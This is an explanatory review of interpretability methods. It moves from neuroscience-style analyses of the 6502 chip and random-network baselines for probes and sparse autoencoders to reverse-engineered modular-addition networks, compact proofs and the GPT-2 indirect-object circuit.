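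The 186 transistors that each stop a single game when disabled carry out simple, general functions, such as adding, that any game might use. It would therefore be wrong to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors. Suppose that one transistor matters only for a rare instruction, and that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses this instruction while starting up. Disabling the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong. If the experimenters had included a fourth game that used the same instruction, the transistor would no longer have looked specific to Donkey Kong. The lesion shows that the game needs the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

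Researchers could easily make the same mistake with a neural network. If ablating a unit ruins a language model's French but doesn't affect its English or German, the unit might be specific to French, or it might process some feature, such as accented letters, that only the French test sentences contained.

Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning, the tendency of a neuron to fire more for some stimuli than for others. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But none of the five they show is directly related to the brightness of the next pixel, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

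Correlations between transistors were also misleading. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the group's overall activity pattern differed greatly from what 64 independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often assume that it is evidence of how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions. The average activity of whole regions of the chip also had rhythms like those in brain recordings, although these were only by-products of the computation.

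Granger causality did slightly better. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. Jonas and Kording applied this test to the average activity of five regions. It correctly detected that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

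Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. When they compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Someone who knew nothing about the chip would have learned from this that it has a clock, which is useful, but would not have learned how it adds numbers.

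The methods mostly found real regularities, but it was hard to infer from them how the chip worked. Jonas and Kording suggest several improvements. Lesions would be much more informative if the chip did the same calculation at every step, because any transistor that mattered would then have to matter for that calculation. A theory would also help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. Researchers can apply the first suggestion to neural networks fairly easily, for instance by giving a network only sums, but the second is harder because no one designed the network to contain an adder.

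### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists told him that they had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain has spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and it rewires itself as it learns. Evolution shaped the brain, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware, which Sejnowski says is not true of the brain.

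The point about software seems the most important one for neural networks. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their code, which is not part of the processor, so nobody could have learned how Donkey Kong works by studying the transistors alone. Whatever a trained network has learned is in its weights, which is a good reason to expect more from looking inside a network than from looking inside the 6502. But this does not fully defend the methods, because Jonas and Kording were asking how the chip computes, and that answer was in the transistors.

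*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, points out that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer independent, so that game programmers and transistor designers can ignore each other's work. Correlating a transistor with what happens in a game is therefore almost pointless. Training does not keep levels apart in this way, because it adjusts each weight according to its effect on the final output. The neuroscientist guesses that this is why researchers find so many units in language models that respond to something recognisable, and why they can change a model's behaviour by adjusting those units. He or she still thinks that nobody understands a language model as clearly as we understand how turning a key starts an engine.

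Jonas and Kording also left out a useful method, which is to stimulate small parts of a system directly and record the response. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish and destroyed small groups that were active when it swam. The results varied a good deal. After losing one area that scientists thought important for swimming, the fish swam more often. The team then stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded. Benster imagines doing this to the chip. An experimenter could identify a logic gate by setting the inputs of a few transistors and watching the output, then work up to an adder, and finally combine the pieces using the wiring diagram.

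This would probably work on the 6502 if the experimenter knew the boundaries between modules. Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy. Activation patching gives researchers similar control over a neural network, but they also have to decide which parts belong together.

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, replied in Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip does not mean a whole field will fail after decades of developing special tools and theories. But he agreed that data are not enough. Kepler described how the planets move, but it took Newton's concepts of force and gravity to explain why.

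Seol (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that people who study language models with probes, activation patching and attention maps are repeating the neuroscientists' mistake, because they have no theory of which structures in a network do which jobs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion parameters, some fifty million times the number of transistors in the 6502. Seol reasons that if the small system is hard to interpret even with complete knowledge of it, the added complexity of the large one can only make interpretation harder.

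The argument from size is weak, because engineers can interpret the 6502 well, and only a particular set of methods failed. Seol also treats activation patching as a way to map correlations, but it is an intervention, and a more informative one than anything Jonas and Kording tried on the chip. Seol's point about theory is better, and Lewicki makes a similar one, as do Jonas and Kording. Seol would base the theory on the anatomy of the cortex and use it to build networks from structurally different modules. These might be easier to understand, but building them would not help much with understanding existing networks.

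### Finding something where there is nothing

The methods failed to find the 6502's mechanism. Researchers can also make the opposite error and find a mechanism that isn't there. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotional situations. A scan consists of thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 cubes contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass.

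*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and worse ones. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has the same design as a real network but has learned nothing. The paper reports a small demonstration that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a random version of BERT, an early language model. Some patterns of activation correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a probe also did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss.

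The paper collects many other cases. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Méloux and colleagues found a related problem with methods that intervene on a network. They examined every possible explanation of some very small networks and found many incompatible ones that fitted, even when the networks were random.

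The most detailed evidence concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three randomised versions of each model. One version had the model's weights from before training. In the other two, they replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

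To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had a separate language model read texts that activate the feature and write a short description of it. The same model then saw texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. No one could have told from the average score alone whether the features came from the trained version or the random one. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

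Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different baseline. They kept the trained language model, mainly Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the feature directions at random, another fixed the patterns that activate each feature at random, and a third let the directions move only a limited way from a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily a language model could describe their features, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit particular facts.

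Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

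The results on Gemma are a little less damaging than they look, because none of the baselines was completely random. In the third version, for example, training could turn a direction by up to about 37 degrees. That is a large change in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The experiment shows that the usual scores do not distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a partly trained one, which is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on them.

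### Explanations as statistical estimates

As a remedy, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A pollster who questions a thousand people reports a margin of error because another thousand would have given a slightly different result. Similarly, a researcher who explains a network has seen only some of its activations, on some inputs, and might have reached a different explanation with others.

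The first step is to state what the explanation has to do. The researcher chooses the inputs, a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a way to measure errors. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the question might be which part of speech each word is, the allowed explanations would be simple classifiers, and the error would be the share of words that a classifier gets wrong. In general, the error of an explanation e is

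L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For an account of a mechanism, the questions should include what happens when someone changes an activation. The best explanation is the one with the smallest L. If even that one has a large error, the researcher has allowed the wrong kinds of explanation.

The researcher then names the rival hypotheses. A network whose weights are all random tests the hypothesis that training had nothing to do with the result. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer matters, and a partly trained network could show when the structure appeared. Shuffling the labels, so that a review's label no longer depends on whether the review is positive, tests whether the probe would find a pattern even in arbitrary labels.

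Next comes the test itself. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

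Finally, the researcher reports how much the explanation changes with different data, settings or random starting points, and what sort of claim it supports. If several explanations fit equally well, the researcher should report them all. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. The paper describes it as the deeper problem, and a random baseline cannot solve it.

The paper applies the test to three probes. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing on 1,000 sentences, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random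 layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between trained and random was far too large to be due to chance.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT's layers add nothing. If the threshold was the usual 5%, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as each trained layer. But the task had limited data, and the test averaged each sentence's activations together. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a larger study might well find a difference. Still, a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have been much too confident.

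One objection is that these failures come from particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical, so researchers might as well apply them consistently. This seems right, and the tests often take few resources to run. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption is sensible but rather broad, since much research on networks is exploratory, and readers may not be able to tell when a researcher has stopped exploring.

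### Whether structure in a random network is real

A random network differs from the dead salmon in that its activations hold information about its input. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so anything the analysis found there was noise. But even a random BERT assigns the word "excellent" the same list of numbers every time, and some trace of that list remains in the later layers. A probe can learn to associate this trace with positive reviews. The information it finds is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

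The control in Heap and colleagues' experiment supports this reading. When a word's embedding changed each time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, even though the model's weights were still the trained ones. Features from the random models also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. The average score does not reflect this difference because a feature like "the word *London*" is easy to describe and check.

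Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the structure in random networks. A random network may preserve the sparseness of language, where any one concept comes up only occasionally, or it may amplify that sparseness or even create its own. They show with toy models that both explanations are plausible, but do not decide between them. In either case, a sparse autoencoder could accurately describe what a random network does, even though the network does little. Chess may be different, because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

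A random baseline is therefore better for measuring what training added than for deciding what is real, and the measurement depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In the geography test, the random versions kept Pythia's trained embeddings. Training had already placed London near Paris in those embeddings, so the baseline included much of what the model had learned about places. The test shows what the later layers added, and would badly underestimate the geographical information in the whole model.

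A random baseline would not have caught the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor either. A chip with randomly connected transistors would presumably not start any game, so no lesion could stop just one, and the 186 transistors that each stop a single game in the real 6502 would easily pass a comparison with that baseline. It would still be wrong to conclude that each transistor's function is specific to one game, because the lesions show which transistors a game needs, not what those transistors do. Jonas and Kording would have needed a different experiment to correct the mistake, such as making the chip repeat the same sum.

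## A small network that adds numbers, reverse-engineered and checked by proof

Researchers can train a neural network only to add numbers, which avoids the problem Jonas and Kording had with three different games. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and worked out how it adds. Many researchers now regard this network as one of the best-understood trained networks. Researchers have since found gaps in the explanation and similar networks that it doesn't fit.

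The task is addition modulo p, or adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and taking the remainder after dividing by p. A 12-hour clock works this way, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues chose the prime number 113 for p. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and looks up an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for each of the three. An attention layer then brings information about both input numbers to the position of the equals sign, and a layer of 512 units processes it. The last step gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest one.

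There are only 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight that the training examples do not keep large. The network soon got all its training sums right, while its accuracy on the test sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the test sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022. The network could not have memorized the answers to thousands of sums it never saw in training, so it must have learned some method of adding.

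### Adding by turning round a circle

The method places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. A frequency k determines how many steps round the circle separate one number from the next. If θ = 2πk/p is the angle between them, the network does the following for each of a few frequencies:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(θa) and sin(θa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b.
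2. The middle layers multiply these coordinates and combine the products to get the point for a + b:
   cos(θ(a+b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb)
   sin(θ(a+b)) = sin(θa)cos(θb) + cos(θa)sin(θb)
3. The output weights compare this point with the point for each possible answer c, which gives c a score of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The network then adds up each answer's scores from all the frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the right answer.

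Suppose p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The angle between neighbouring numbers is about 51.4°, which puts 3 at 154° with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at 257° with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The formulas in step 2 give (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1. In step 3, c = 1 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1, while c = 2 scores cos(2π × 6/7), or about 0.62, and c = 0 has the same score as c = 2. All the other answers have negative scores.

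A second frequency makes the right answer stand out more. With k = 2, the numbers go round the circle in a different order, and the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5 instead of 0 and 2. The right answer scores 1 again, for a total of 2, while the best wrong answers total 0.40. This matters more for p = 113, where two wrong answers score about 0.998 at any single frequency.

### Evidence from weights, ablations and training

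The network's embeddings could have used any of 56 frequencies, but only six were noticeably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the 512 units to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured the units' activations along the ten corresponding directions, they found the sines and cosines of a + b, which accounted for 93–98% of the variation. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

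Patterns like these could still be by-products, as the rhythms in the 6502 were, so the researchers also tested the network with frequencies removed. Removing any one of the five from the logits greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Removing only the ten directions from the units' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

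The improvement after removing everything else is especially good evidence for the explanation. The researchers could check every possible input, so they knew that what they removed was mostly noise rather than a second behaviour. The account of individual units is less complete. Simple formulas with a single frequency captured at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units, and replacing those units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The formulas fit the other 79 units less well.

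Nanda and colleagues then used the explanation to study grokking, and found that the sudden change in behaviour followed a long, gradual change inside the network. They went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies (restricted loss) and how badly it did on its training sums without them (excluded loss). For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its test loss hardly changed. Its performance on the test sums jumped after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

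Researchers can apply these measures only after someone has explained the finished network, because nobody knows beforehand which frequencies it will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that such measures are typically applied retroactively. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training data they generalized without delay.

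The review also describes the rival account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. They used it to predict, and then find, two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that can add loses the ability when it trains further on too few sums, and in "semi-grokking" the delayed jump in accuracy stops partway. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count this account as mechanistic, but it seems to have led to more discoveries about training than Nanda and colleagues' account, which explains far more about the finished network.

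### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in the network's design can lead it to learn a different method. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. The team trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, in which the weight given to each number depends on the input, and it learned the clock. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the two embeddings in fixed proportions. It had no easy way to multiply, and learned a method they named the pizza.

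The pizza method starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. In the example with p = 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction 206°, halfway between 154° and 257°. Doubling that angle gives 411°, one full turn plus 51°, which is the angle for 1. Any two numbers whose sum is 1 have a midpoint on the same line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices. The score for c becomes

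|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The second is the clock's score. For 3 + 5 the distance is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 and c = 2 scores 0.39. For 0 + 3 the distance is only 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and its closest rivals score 0.14. A little noise could reverse their order.

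The two methods therefore predict different logits, even if every answer is right. In the constant-attention network, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the difference a − b, as the pizza formula implies, while in the other network it depended on the difference much less. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got only 33% of sums right with that one circle but 91% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

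Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Those with less attention mostly learned the pizza method and those with more the clock method, though some may have used one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Many networks fitted neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

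Like the two sorting programs, these networks reach the same answers by different steps. Nanda and colleagues' explanation does not apply to most of the networks in this study, even though they are all small transformers that add.

Neither team had explained how the layer of units does its part, and it isn't obvious how such simple units could double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an answer for pizza networks. Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by 2φ. The directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units' outputs is then like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each unit. With θ = 2πk/p as before, the area is

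∫ ReLU[cos(θ(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ(a+b−c))

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and φ covers a full turn. The right-hand side is the clock's score multiplied by a constant. In their main network, the rectangles missed the true area by only 3–5%.

Yip and colleagues then found that the full logits of their constant-attention network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (98% of the variation against 86%), even though the network uses the pizza method. They traced this to weaker waves at double each main frequency, which Zhong and colleagues had seen but thought hardly mattered to the network's answers. These waves strengthen the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weak. This correction makes the network's output look like the clock's, so even a close fit to the logits can suggest the wrong mechanism.

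### Other groups, and attempts to unify the accounts

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one, and a network can learn to predict that one from the other two. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way. They turn each operation into a matrix, a table of numbers that describes a movement in space, then multiply the matrices and look up the answer. For addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and this is the method Nanda and colleagues had found.

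Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task in 2024 and disagreed. In their account, a unit detects whether the answer belongs to a certain set, such as all the rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. If the answer is not in the set, the unit raises the scores of all the answers outside it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had correctly described individual units but not how the units combine. They found sets of points that the matrices rearrange without moving any point outside its set. For rearrangements of four objects, for example, the weights contained the four corners of a tetrahedron, and every rearrangement moves those corners in the same way as the objects. Each unit uses a pair of points from such a set. The earlier team's matrices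 and the later team's sets of answers both follow from this arrangement.

It also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix for five objects much more often than another kind of the same size, a puzzle that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had left unsolved. The first kind has a set of five points and so needs 5² = 25 units, while the second needs at least ten points and so at least 100 units. Accounting for an observation that an explanation was not designed for is one of the virtues on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list.

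Interventions had not settled the dispute. An intervention supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict a different result. Stander and colleagues had tested their account by changing parts of the network, and the results did not contradict it. But Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests on a network for which that account could not be true.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A frequency in the network is less exact because it favours all the answers close to the right one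 on its circle. In the example with p = 7, the first frequency favours 0, 1 and 2 and the second favours 4, 1 and 5, so 1 is the only answer that both favour.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p, assuming that each unit follows a wave of a single frequency. Their trained networks, which had up to four layers, closely matched this logarithmic growth. The exception was the simplest design, with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns every possible frequency.

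This unifies the clock and the pizza without removing the difference between them. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a method of searching a network of points that programmers can implement with different data structures. The abstract description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which sums will fail after an ablation requires knowing whether the network takes midpoints.

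### Why training produces waves

A network could add in many other ways, so explaining how the trained network works does not show why training leads to sines and cosines. Two papers from 2026 address this question for networks simpler than a transformer, with one hidden layer and no attention.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with 512 units on addition modulo 23. Each unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned in each unit grows fastest until it dominates. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. Each unit gives only a noisy signal of the right answer, but the noise largely cancels across hundreds of units with different frequencies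 and alignments. They also divide grokking into three stages, in which the network first memorises and weight decay then prunes and refines the waves.

He and colleagues describe the weights as mixtures of waves from the start. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this presupposes what it should explain, and derive the waves from the training data instead. If the first number is 3, the answer is three places further round the circle than the second number. The data therefore consist of shifts, one for each possible first number. Shifting most patterns produces a different pattern, but a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. When the weights are small, these shifts determine how the weights change, so each frequency grows or shrinks independently of the others.

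Let u and v be the strengths of one frequency in a unit's weights for the first and second numbers, and w its strength in the output weights. Once the three waves line up,

rate of change of u ≈ C·v·w − λu

and similar equations hold for v and w. C is a constant and λ is the amount of weight decay. Suppose C = 1, λ = 0.1 and all three strengths are equal. If they start at 0.12, the first term is 0.0144 and the second 0.012, so the frequency grows. If they start at 0.08, the terms are 0.0064 and 0.008, and it dies out. Weight decay sets a threshold that only some frequencies in some units pass.

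Wang and colleagues tested this on networks whose training data included 10% wrong answers. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the answers, including the wrong ones, and failed on new sums. With weight decay set to λ = 0.0005, it learned to add and ignored the wrong answers. With twice that much, it did not learn. The same analysis predicted which patterns would appear in a network trained on another operation, XOR.

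A derivation that predicts from the data, before training, what form the weights will take is closer to Hempel's idea of explanation by law than anything in the original account of the network. But it assumes small starting weights and units whose response is smooth near zero, so it does not strictly apply to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

### Short proofs as a test of understanding

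The disputes over the clock, the pizza and groups all involved explanations that had passed some reasonable tests. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, compact proofs of accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later rated this method above three others.

A compact proof comes from a program C that reads the weights of a network M and returns a number. The researchers must show that, for every possible network,

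C(M) ≤ true accuracy of M

The record of running C on a particular network is then a proof about that network, and a faster program gives a shorter proof. The simplest program runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but running it becomes impossible when there are too many inputs. A program that always returns 0 is very fast but gives no information about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a tighter bound tends to require a longer proof. A good explanation should improve this trade-off, because someone who knows how a network works has less to check.

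Gross and colleagues tried this on a simpler task than addition: picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their transformers, which had attention but no layer of units, gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and copied whatever they attended to. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the explanation checked only inputs with at most three different numbers, and took about four million times fewer operations. Proofs that used the whole explanation were shorter still, but gave a much weaker guarantee.

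The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Each part of the network differs slightly from its idealised description, and in practice these errors mostly do no harm. But unless the explanation covers how they combine, the proof must allow for all of them pushing towards the same wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues used the same standard to judge the explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so if it gives the correct answer for one input, it does so for all of them. The program then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from those of the idealised network, and counts the inputs for which the difference is too small to change the answer.

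| Work | Task | What the proof bounds | Checking every input | Using the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Largest of four numbers | Accuracy, averaged over 151 networks | 99.9%, about 2⁴⁷ operations | At least 95.3% with 2²⁵ operations, or 70.2% with 2²¹ |
| Wu and colleagues | Combining rearrangements of five objects | Accuracy of each of 100 networks | 100%, 2.20 seconds | At least 95% for 45 networks but 0% for about half, 0.75 seconds |
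| Yip and colleagues | Addition modulo 59 | Error in one layer's estimate of an area | 3–5% | At most 48–70% |

Only the last row concerns modular addition, and the result there isn't a guarantee of accuracy. None of these results proves that the network Nanda and colleagues studied adds correctly, although anyone can confirm that it does by running all 12,769 sums.

The networks for which Wu and colleagues' proof failed were perhaps the most informative. All of them had the features that the two earlier teams had described, so they would probably have passed ordinary tests of the explanation. Wu and colleagues looked more closely and found that many did not work as their explanation described. Some, for instance, lacked units for certain pairs of points.

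But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Stander and colleagues' account gave a bound of 0% for every network, yet much of its description of individual units is true. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to decide how to turn an informal account into a program, and may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. A proof of accuracy also covers only the finished network's answers, so it would not help anyone choose between theories of grokking.

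### From 113 numbers to a language model

The adding network shows that training can produce an exact procedure that people can state, test and partly derive from the data, so it can make sense to look for rules inside a network. But modular addition was a favourable case. Mathematicians had understood the task for centuries, and the Fourier transform, a standard tool for finding waves in data, made the weights readable almost at once. There is no comparable mathematics for tasks such as judging whether an email is rude. The result also doesn't show how often large models contain such procedures.

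Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took much manual work on a network with a single circuit, and that larger models would need automated methods. A language model has many circuits and might add quite differently when addition is one of thousands of skills, as researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in the small networks, a change to the attention layer can replace one method of adding with another, so researchers should probably recheck an explanation whenever a company releases a new version of a model.

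Proofs also need an exact definition of a correct output, which exists for sums but not for most of what people ask of chatbots. They become weaker as a network gets larger, because they must assume the worst case for more small errors. Even for the one-layer networks that pick the largest of four numbers and are right 99.9% of the time, the shorter proofs based on the full explanation could guarantee only about 70% accuracy.

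## A circuit in GPT-2 and whether it is the only explanation

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a skill that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had learned from ordinary text. The skill is called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

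Wang and colleagues made test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured GPT-2's performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 contains something like this procedure.

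### How the circuit works

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in a text, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to that position. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The proposed circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. Five of the groups do the main work:

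1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information less directly. Previous-token heads have already marked the word after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads attend to the marked word.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and collect this information.
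3. Three name-mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the names and copy what they attend to. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The sixth group, two negative name movers, lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss from confident mistakes. The last group, eight backup name movers, takes over the copying if someone disables the regular name movers.

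Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on one from the same template with three unrelated names, so that there was no repeated name to cross out. They then replaced one head's output with its value from the second run, but only along the paths that lead directly to a chosen destination. When the destination was the model's output, patching any of three heads, the name movers, greatly reduced the logit difference. They then made the name movers the destination, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process to find the earlier groups.

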